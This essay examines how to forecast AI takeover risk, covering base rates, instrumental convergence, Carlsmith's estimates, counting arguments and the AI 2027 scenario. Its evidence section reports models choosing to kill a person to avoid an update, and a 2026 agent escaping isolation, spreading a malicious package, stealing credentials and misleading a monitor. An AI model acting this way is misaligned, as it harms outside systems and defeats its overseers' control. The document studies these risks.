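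Barnett pictured AI systems growing up within human society, learning from human culture and filling roles made for people, and he called this a fairly simple extension of existing trends. In another reply, a critic said that this picture also relied on intuition and metaphor, but with steps that were harder to see. Barnett had presented it as an illustration, not an argument, but the objection has some force because a reader would need to know which trends he was extending and how far.

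### Failed prophecies of doom

Sceptics' favourite reference class is past predictions that technology would bring disaster. In *The Global Warming Alarm*, the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong (not the Armstrong who studied famous AI predictions) built such a class systematically. They searched the literature and asked experts for cases similar to the alarm over climate change, and received 71 proposals. They kept 26 in which experts, politicians and the media had endorsed a forecast of catastrophe from human activity and people had called for strong action. By their coding, none of the 26 forecasts was accurate. Green expected the alarm over warming to fade like the others.

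In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman disputed how Green and Armstrong had coded the two of their 26 cases that he knew well. They had marked the forecast that radon gas in homes causes lung cancer as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon protects people. Gelman considered that a minority view, and a commenter familiar with the research would have marked the forecast as accurate. Gelman also objected that radon and power lines could harm only a limited number of people, while the feared effects of warming include flooded countries. He still liked the general approach and thought that studying small risks might help people understand large ones if the analysis made the extrapolation explicit.

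The way researchers collect cases can also produce a record in which every warning was false. Green and Armstrong asked experts about past "alarm", a word that suggests the warning was false, whereas people tend to remember a warning that proved right as a discovery. A warning that people heed can also look false afterwards, because the harm never comes. Global temperatures have continued to rise since the study, so a forecaster who trusted this reference class over climate physics would have been misled.

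Past predictions of human extinction are also a flawed reference class, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. The observed success rate would be zero however high the risk had been. Failed predictions do show that intelligent people with plausible arguments can be confident and wrong, so neither confidence nor plausibility is enough reason to accept a prediction.

### "AI is different"

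People who fear AI usually answer that it differs in kind from everything on such lists. Critics reply that this premise lets people dismiss any base rate. If the feared system doesn't exist yet, those who fear it can always describe it as different in whatever way they need, and no evidence about present systems will count against them. The critics also say that arguments of the form "this time is different" have a poor record. Planners make a similar claim when they treat every project as unique, and *Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, lists this "uniqueness bias" among the proposed causes of cost overruns.

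Critics who cite the poor record of past warnings about technology are also relying on a reference class, and they rarely count its members. A participant in one LessWrong exchange asked for a full list of technologies and the predictions people had made about them. He noted that people have also wrongly predicted that inventions would make life better or change nothing. Some technologies really were different from what came before, as nuclear weapons were from every earlier explosive.

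The premise that AI differs from earlier technologies is more useful when people identify a specific difference and the comparison it invalidates. For example, software can be copied in seconds, which is a good reason not to infer the speed of AI adoption from that of the electric motor, but not a reason to ignore past overruns when budgeting for a data centre.

Sceptics who call AI a normal technology have also chosen a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor reject probabilities of extinction because no reference class fits, but they compare AI with electricity and the internet, whose economic effects took decades to spread. This class is reasonable for forecasting how quickly businesses will adopt AI, since many technologies have gone through that process and left records. It is much weaker evidence on whether AI will do all intellectual work. Electricity never did, but nobody had a clear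 account of how it could, whereas researchers are building AI for roughly that purpose. A class containing only tools that people controlled also cannot show whether people will control AI. Using it for that question assumes the answer, as does using only the example of humans and gorillas.

### How comparisons perform in tests

The best evidence for reference classes comes from construction. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues collected the costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. According to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, final costs exceeded estimates by an average of 44.7 percent for rail, 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4 percent for roads. A planner can therefore improve an estimate for a new railway by raising it to reflect past overruns. Overruns still vary widely between projects, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points for rail and 62 for bridges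 and tunnels.

Britain made such adjustments mandatory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average overrun there fell from 38 percent to 5 percent. She also compared British projects with American ones, whose planners had not adopted the method. The British projects' chance of finishing within budget was 12 percent above target, while the American projects' chance was 17 percent below.

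This is an improvement in forecasting, but it may not have made the projects cheaper. Suppose planners estimate £100 million and the final bill is £138 million, an overrun of 38 percent. If they raise the estimate to £131 million and the bill stays the same, the overrun is only 5 percent. Bigger budgets may also raise costs, since managers tend to spend the money they have. The comparison is also imperfect because the government no longer held records of the earlier projects, so Park had to rely on an average from a 2002 review of large public projects.

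Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on reference class forecasting and found that most direct comparisons favoured it. An exception was Iceland, where transport estimates were already fairly accurate and the method had little to correct. In a study of Turkish building projects, reference classes gave the most accurate forecasts early on, but statistical models did better once the design was complete. Comparison with other cases seems most useful when little is known about the case at hand. The choice of class can matter a lot even when the data are good, since the review reports average overruns of 157 percent for Olympic Games, 96 percent for dams and 73 percent for information technology.

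Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested analogies by asking experts to predict the decisions people had made in eight conflicts. Experts who used their unaided judgement were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. Others listed similar cases, rated how similar each one was and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the conflict. An administrator then used a rule to derive forecasts from their answers, and these forecasts were right 46 percent of the time. Accuracy reached 60 percent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Those experts may have known more about such conflicts, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the procedure.

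A later experiment gave weaker support. In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami gave business students a disguised description of a real space mission and asked what share of its scientific objectives it would achieve. The students chose from five ranges, so random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Students using unaided judgement were right 22.6 percent of the time, those using a looser version of structured analogies 27.3 percent, and groups that discussed their analogies 57.1 percent.

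The first two percentages match 12 correct answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44, so listing analogies may not have produced any more correct answers. The groups' success rate matches four out of seven. The same students took part in all three stages over about a week. The groups had two hours and internet access, compared with five minutes for unaided judgement. The groups' better result could have come from extra time, practice or information. Green and Armstrong had found that collaboration did not help.

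These results transfer poorly to AI takeover. Rail planners can correct a new estimate because past estimates for similar lines mostly erred in the same direction. Takeover forecasters have to rely on comparisons with species, inventions and weapons, which have little in common. The experts who did best with structured analogies had lived through something similar, but nobody has experience of losing control to a more capable intelligence. The experiments also tested whether people could pick the right outcome from a short list, whereas a takeover forecaster has to tell a 1 percent risk from a 10 percent risk. Checking that skill would take many comparable cases.

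Base rates suit timelines better, because history contains many research goals that scientists pursued for decades. Researchers could test Davidson's approach by listing the goals scientists had in 1950, including those they later abandoned, and assigning each a first-trial probability without looking at the result. They could then check how many of these goals scientists had reached by 1980 or 2010. The test would show whether such priors are usually too high or too low, though it would not establish when AGI will arrive.

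## How much of the takeover argument is first-principles reasoning, and how has such reasoning fared?

No past case closely resembles an AI takeover, so people who fear one argue mostly from general premises about agents and how developers train them. In outline, the argument has four premises:

1. Developers will build capable AI agents, meaning systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of goals (trend extrapolation and first principles).
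2. Power is useful for almost any goal, so capable agents will tend to seek it (first principles).
3. Training may give agents goals that their developers did not intend (first principles, with support from experiments and the analogy with evolution).
4. A capable enough agent that sought power over humans would get it (first principles and the analogy with humans and other species).

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. It is his answer to the objection that an AI clever enough to defeat humanity would also understand that it shouldn't. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Greater intelligence would make it better at losing but wouldn't give it the goal of winning. Carlsmith adds that the thesis covers only what is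 possible. High intelligence could still tend to come with certain goals in practice, so the thesis doesn't show how likely bad goals are.

### Power as a means to other ends

The second premise is a form of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that certain intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list of these aims, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats, is self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. For example, more computers would help both an agent that wants to cure cancer and one that wants to win chess tournaments.

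Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many agents are likely to pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

The takeover argument needs the last claim, which is much stronger than the first. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

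In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the thesis on a mathematical footing. They modelled an agent that moves between states, each of which carries a reward, and defined the power of a state *s* as

power(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward for the present state, and *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from that state. The factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The average is over the rewards the agent might have. Turner and colleagues proved that a state offering at least the options of another has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among states. Shutdown leaves an agent with no further options, so under most shuffles the agent does better by avoiding it.

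For example, suppose a patient agent has to settle permanently in one of four states, each with a different reward, and one of the states is shutdown. Shutdown has the highest reward in a quarter of the arrangements of the rewards, so the agent does better by staying on in the other three quarters. Thorstad replies with a thought experiment about Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If 97 dream states replace the single shutdown state, the agent does best by entering Dreamland in 97 percent of arrangements.

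If such counts predict behaviour, developers could make AI safe by offering it a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much alike, the count doesn't predict how it will respond to Dreamland or to shutdown. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Other philosophers have reached mixed conclusions. Dmitri Gallow found that randomly chosen desires would bias an agent towards some choices but guarantee none of them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but thinks it may have limited predictive use, because one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ones that matter for takeover.

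Instrumental convergence is therefore a good reason to expect some power-seeking. Expecting a catastrophic amount also requires believing that AI agents will care little about what happens to humans, and only the premise about training can support that belief.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. He estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

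| Premise | Probability | Kind of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | Trend extrapolation, expert judgement |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | First principles (economics) |
| 3. It is much harder to build such AI so that it won't seek power than to build AI that would, but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | First principles (training) |
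| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | First principles (incentives), with an analogy to climate policy |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | First principles, personal judgement |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Value judgement |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1 percent. Carlsmith called the figure unstable, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Small changes to the probabilities change the result a lot. Raising each by ten percentage points, with a cap of 100 percent, gives about 13 percent, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.6 percent. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates gave a range of about 1 to 40 percent.

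He was least sure how to think about the third premise. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, but thought it might be fairly easy to build one that wouldn't do so in the situations it actually met. He also thought testing would reveal many dangerous systems before release, unless they deliberately behaved well during the tests. On the fifth premise, he thought a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, was very far from the loss of all human control.

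Only the first premise depends mainly on trends, and it has a modest effect on the overall probability of catastrophe. If it were certain and Carlsmith's other numbers stayed the same, that probability would rise from 5.1 to 7.9 percent. If the first two premises were both certain, meaning that developers would definitely build such systems, it would be 9.9 percent.

The third premise matters most, because informed critics differ from Carlsmith most about what training produces. Two people could agree completely about timelines, treat the first two premises as certain, and still reach very different totals. A critic who gave the third premise a probability of 4 percent would get a total of 1 percent, while someone who gave premises 3 to 5 a probability of 98 percent each, and had no doubt about the last, would get 94 percent.

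The argument contains no story and no count of past outcomes, but Carlsmith had two doubts that he described as "outside view". His picture of the future felt like a very specific way for things to go, and he suspected that such visions are usually wrong. Also, most of the people he discussed it with already worried about AI. He tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities, but he gave no calculation showing by how much.

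### Yudkowsky and Soares's case for near certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger version of the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title's claim is conditional on someone building superintelligent AI, so they don't need Carlsmith's first two premises. They treat the conclusion as close to certain, while the probabilities he gives his remaining premises imply about 10 percent. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they call a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict" and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

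The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates the reasoning with an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks. Any of these motives would lead it to paint the barn, but they would produce different behaviour once it was more intelligent or had more control over its surroundings. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the AI will steer towards something that seems pointless to humans, and that human extinction will be a side effect.

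Critics have called this a counting argument. The reasoning is that far more sets of goals would produce good behaviour in training than would produce it everywhere, so training will probably find one of the dangerous sets. The best-known attack on such reasoning is Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (AI Optimists, 2024). It responds mainly to Carlsmith's argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims until it can act on its own.

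Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums. After training on 992 pairs, the network could in principle give any answer to each remaining pair, so the number of functions that fit the training data is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to new problems. Networks trained on the 992 examples still learn to add, although counting the functions would lead one to expect them to memorise the examples and fail at everything else. Networks can also arrive at the bad solutions. In another experiment, researchers deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on the training data but scored no better than about 53 percent on new data, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training from the same region reached 98.5 percent.

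Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should treat all possibilities as equally likely unless one has a reason to favour some. The LessWrong essay *counting arguments in ai safety* demonstrates the problem with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, in which "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the choice works. A random chord of a circle has a 1/3 chance of being longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks a random midpoint.

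One defender answered that human-friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of the total under almost any way of counting. The essay's author replied that very few possible strings of DNA for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet natural selection has produced plenty of animals with legs. The author still treats counting arguments as some evidence, weaker the less the count resembles actual training. This seems right. Counting can show that good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good goals, but it can't support near certainty that the goals will be bad, because that depends on which goals training favours.

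The addition example is limited because the new sums were the same kind of problem as the old ones, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an AI whose situation has changed. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and also came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. This shows that training can instil an unintended goal, though the system was very simple.

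### Do language models learn what people mean?

Thorstad doubts that the same thing would happen on a catastrophic scale in systems trained on much of human writing. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Such answers weaken the early worry that people would have to spell out every human value in a formal goal for AI.

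Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI can know what is good without acting on it. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they point to chatbots that encouraged users' delusions but would call this harmful when asked about it in general terms. Elsewhere in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, they grant that human data makes human-like goals astronomically more likely, but still consider them astronomically unlikely. This second reply is another counting argument and has the same weakness.

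Barnett and colleagues answer that the bad behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares list, such as blackmail, cheating and flattery, is human behaviour and so isn't evidence of alien drives. They also note that it is rare, and that people almost never catch an AI plotting to kill everyone. A commenter on their essay objected that a superintelligence with ordinary human selfishness would be dangerous too. So the point made by Barnett and colleagues counts more against Yudkowsky and Soares's account of AI motives than against the possibility of takeover.

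They add that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory fits any evidence. The two treat misbehaviour as support for the theory but say that friendly behaviour proves little, because companies train for it. Yudkowsky and Soares have a point, since a deceptive AI would also act friendly. But then friendly behaviour can't test the theory, and near certainty would need evidence that could have counted against the theory.

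### One try or many

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that engineers get only one chance. Engineers can test their methods only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but the methods then have to work on AI that is strong enough to do so. If the methods fail at that point, nobody will be left to correct them.

Barnett and colleagues think this divides AI too sharply into weak and all-powerful. They compare AI to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AI to spend time in a similar intermediate position, where people can notice failures and fix them, as companies have done with successive language models. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, makes a related objection in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). He is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with today's methods in a world like today's.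 But he expects powerful AI that is not yet superhuman to come first, and researchers to have much more experience of AI misbehaving by then. He thinks the book barely explains why none of this would help.

A commenter compared alignment research to alchemy and said Shlegeris was hoping to get from there to a successful first moon landing in about three years, with AI doing much of the work. The time available depends partly on the pace of AI progress, so METR's finding that progress has sped up at Anthropic supports the commenter's view, but it doesn't show that the research needs more time than there will be.

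Carlsmith's position is between the two. He expected smaller failures to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. But he said this could go wrong if AI improved too quickly, if safer systems lost out to cheaper ones, or if a system behaved well for years until seizing power became worthwhile. Only the last would leave people with no visible failures to learn from.

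### What tests and incidents have added

In 2023, little direct evidence supported the premises about motives. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which an AI satisfies the letter of its instructions but not their purpose. In one boat-racing game, an agent drove in circles hitting targets for points and never finished the race. Evidence that AI systems learn the wrong goal from correct instructions was weaker, and there was no public example of a misaligned AI seeking power.

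Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk, none of them sceptics. Several said that evidence from existing systems was only a small part of why they worried. One guessed that theoretical arguments made up 60 percent of the case and examples 40 percent. At that time, the takeover argument rested mainly on first principles, even by its supporters' account.

Tests in 2025 produced behaviour closer to what the theory predicts. According to Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, an early version of Claude Opus 4 forged legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware. In a scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine of ten models from several companies chose to kill a person to avoid an update. These tests show that models can behave this way, but a model may treat an artificial scenario as a story to continue.

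In 2026 some models broke into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first cases in July, shortly after OpenAI reported that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment. A longer assessment that Anthropic published in September covered four incidents. Each model had to find a secret piece of information on a target computer. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

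In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed for an email account. When that failed, it used a free email service to register with PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real security company's database.

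Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. It later reran the models from midway through the incidents with altered evidence. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the evidence that the systems were real was made clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic therefore judged the behaviour misaligned, citing biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task.

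The Mythos 5 case fits instrumental convergence on a small scale, since the model sought money, accounts and credentials as means to an unrelated end. But its task was to break into a computer, so some of this behaviour may have come from the instructions. The model also ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. The incidents are direct evidence that a capable agent can cause unauthorised harm while pursuing an assigned task. They do not show an AI with a lasting goal of its own, let alone one that wants control over humans. They also provide little evidence about whether such an AI would succeed, because no model was trying to hold on to power against people who wanted to stop it.

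The absence of concealment is only partly reassuring. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers, and weak evidence from its internal activity suggested that its statements might not match its internal state. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, although it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

Both sides of the dispute about gradual correction can draw on these events. Anthropic found the failures, changed its tests and reported better behaviour in newer models. In a recreation of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning, and it didn't discover one January incident until August. Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation also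 misled an automated monitor that read its reasoning. Better monitoring might have caught the behaviour sooner. A configuration error will not explain every case, however. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incident as serious as these four. In most of those transcripts, the model probably had no opportunity to break into a real system, so a base rate of four in 481 million would greatly understate how often models do so when they can.

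### Earlier forecasts from first principles

First-principles reasoning has produced some remarkable forecasts. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as moonshine. The physicist Leo Szilard then reasoned that neutrons could enter atomic nuclei easily because they carry no charge. If some element released more neutrons than it absorbed, the neutrons would multiply with each step and the reaction would sustain itself.

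Szilard didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction, and his first candidates failed. But after the discovery that uranium nuclei split, physicists could measure how many neutrons the splitting released, and in 1942 the first reactor sustained one. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use Szilard to argue that one can foresee a technology without knowing when it will arrive. Even in 1939, when he warned the American government about atomic weapons, he could not have known that the first would be ready in six years.

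The chemist Svante Arrhenius was also right about the effect but wrong about the timing. In 1896 he used measurements of how gases absorb heat to calculate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 to 6 degrees Celsius. The current best estimate is about 3 degrees. He later wrote that industry might noticeably change the amount of carbon dioxide within a few centuries, but the amount has already risen by more than 40 percent since then.

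First-principles reasoning has fared worse with molecular nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler argued from physics and the example of living cells that people would build tiny machines able to assemble almost anything atom by atom. He warned that those able to copy themselves might get out of control. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that the machines' fingers would be too thick and too sticky to place single atoms. A 2006 review by the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed or error rate of such manufacturing. Forty years after the book, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Drexler may still be right about what is possible, but his argument was a poor guide to what engineers would soon achieve.

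Szilard and Arrhenius both worked from theories that physicists had tested in other settings, and each forecast depended on a quantity that someone could measure. Drexler also started from established physics, but his conclusion required a long series of engineering steps that nobody had tried. People remember these three cases partly because of how they turned out. No scored sample of first-principles forecasts exists, and even the largest collections of old technology forecasts have no category for them. So nobody knows how often such reasoning succeeds, or whether these differences usually separate the successes from the failures.

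By this comparison, the takeover argument is closer to Drexler's forecast than to Szilard's. Researchers can now measure how often a model takes unauthorised actions in a given test, and can use these rates to judge whether one model is safer than another. But they have no tested theory that connects the rates to a loss of human control, and no threshold like *k* = 1 above which such a loss becomes possible.

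## How much do AI scenarios prove, and do scenarios improve forecasts?

First-principles arguments give reasons why a capable AI might seek power, but they leave open how it would get from a company's servers to control of the world. A scenario narrative fills in the steps. In the best-known example, *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. China steals one of these systems in February 2027. A month later OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. By September its newest system, Agent-4, has goals its makers did not intend, and safety staff find signs that it is sabotaging their research. Someone leaks their memo about it to the press, and a committee of company and government officials has to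 decide whether to slow down.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on, AI systems come to run nearly everything, and in 2030 they kill almost all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and humans stay in control.

### How the authors wrote AI 2027

The authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a situation in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control.

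In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, co-author Eli Lifland says that the authors also tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but everything they came up with required more cooperation between governments than they found realistic. This shows what the authors assumed, but writers with different views of Washington and Beijing might have found an ending they believed. Lifland adds that a single ending might have made the authors look more certain than they were.

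Five research supplements accompany the story. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that they turn a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". The research supports some parts of the story much more than others:

| Claim in the story | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | A forecast that the authors made early and copied into the story |
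| Superhuman coder in March 2027 | Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's own estimate from early 2024; the published model came later |
| Superintelligence nine months after that | Judgement, with a takeoff model guiding the spacing of the milestones |
| What the AI systems want | The likeliest entry on a list of hypotheses, at perhaps 10 to 20 percent |
| China's theft of a model | Judgement, with support from a security forecast |
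| The leak, the committee's vote, a deal between the United States and China, the biological weapon | Judgement and the tabletop exercises, with no model |

Lifland describes the timelines and takeoff models as mainly an explanation of the authors' reasoning. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median had moved later, to 2028, but moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of work, and he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. The model was therefore a check on the date rather than its source. Kokotajlo has said that they would have rewritten the story if they had concluded from the model that 2027 was implausible.

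*AI 2027* explains in its notes that its evidence gets weaker as the story goes on. Through the end of 2026, it mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, AI speeds up AI research, and *AI 2027* estimates that progress could be up to five times faster or slower than in the story. By October 2027, it is guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The takeover comes after this point, so it is the part least supported by measurement.

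In March 2027 of the story, OpenBrain's models stop reasoning in written English and start using strings of numbers that people can't read. AI 2027 says that if models were still thinking in mostly faithful English when they began to automate research, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

### The timelines model and its critics

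*Timelines Forecast*, by Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), contains the model behind the 2027 date. One of its two methods extends METR's trend in 80 percent time horizons. The horizon was 15 minutes in March 2025, and Lifland and Jurkovic put the doubling time at 4.5 months. Jurkovic's central estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was 1.5 months. Lifland's was 10 years, partly because he thought METR's tasks were easier than real work.

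They also gave a probability of 40 to 45 percent to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The total time for all future doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The table shows how long it takes to reach each threshold from 15 minutes, before any allowance for AI speeding up research (with 167 working hours in a month and 2,000 in a year).

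| Horizon needed | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. This delays the superhuman coder by 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but by only eight months if doubling times shrink. The early date thus depends heavily on shrinking doubling times, which make the disagreement over thresholds almost irrelevant.

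The second method starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. It then adds an estimated number of months for each remaining gap, such as handling large codebases or working without feedback. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that this approach has a poor record, because people discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks more obviously fell far short of general intelligence, though people once expected a machine that mastered chess to be generally intelligent.

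A physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed criticism in June 2025, pointing out that the 10 percent figure had little justification and that the simulation treated it as certain. Two superexponential curves fitted METR's data almost equally well, yet one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. When run backwards, the model implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic thought AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 percent. The simulation also never used the curve that Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted to RE-Bench scores, relying instead on dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.

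The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes several mistakes. The model's poor fit when run backward came largely from a bug in how the code calculated AI's effect on research. In one example, AI should have made progress 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.06. Fixing this delayed the median by about nine months. All the corrections together, including those from a second critic, moved Lifland's median under the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to 30 percent.

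The authors still defended the exercise because people have to make choices that depend on timelines, such as whether to go to law school, and they think intuition combined with a flawed model is a better guide than intuition alone. They also said they should have given superexponential growth more weight, since an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't establish whether the bend comes in 2027 or 2050. Lifland told AXRP that the shape is very hard to set. He set it partly from his intuition that going from a 100-year task to a 500-year task takes few new skills, because someone who can do the first has already learned to plan and correct mistakes. The early date therefore depends decisively on a judgement about skills, although the model looks like trend extrapolation.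 In a disclaimer added in December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic likewise described the forecast as relying substantially on intuition.

Even at publication, their overall forecasts were later than the story's date. Allowing for factors outside the models, Jurkovic gave a median of 2028, Lifland 2030, and three forecasters from the company FutureSearch 2033. The FutureSearch forecasters expected delays from research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention, and warned in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that working within a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

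The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old models that December. It relates time horizons to effective compute instead of the calendar, so progress in the model slows if investment slows. It put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than before, largely because the AI Futures Project now expected AI to speed up research less in the meantime. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier in April 2026, after time horizons grew faster than they expected and new coding agents impressed them. FutureSearch moved its own forecast from 2032 to 2031.

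These revisions affect the date in AI 2027's title more than the takeover at its end. The takeover depends on the AI systems' goals and on whether anyone can stop them. The timelines model includes neither, so it provides no evidence about takeover even if its forecasts are accurate.

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) describes another use for the scenario. Forecasters write down a detailed path, measure how fast the world is moving along it and adjust their dates. By the project's count, the measurable quantities moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace in 2025. This method can improve a forecast of timing if the world stays near the path, but early agreement is weak evidence about later steps that have different causes. Faster coding agents in 2025 are some evidence that a superhuman coder will arrive, but hardly any evidence about what goals such a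 system would have.

### A trend with a story, and an argument with a story

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined a trend extrapolation with a geopolitical story in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024. He estimated that computing power and algorithmic efficiency were each improving about threefold a year, or roughly tenfold together, and added gains from giving models tools and more time to think. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a clever high-school student. On that scale, another jump of the same size would produce an AI that could do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027. The growth in inputs is a measured trend, but translating it into a school age or a job is an analogy, and the 2027 date depends on that analogy.

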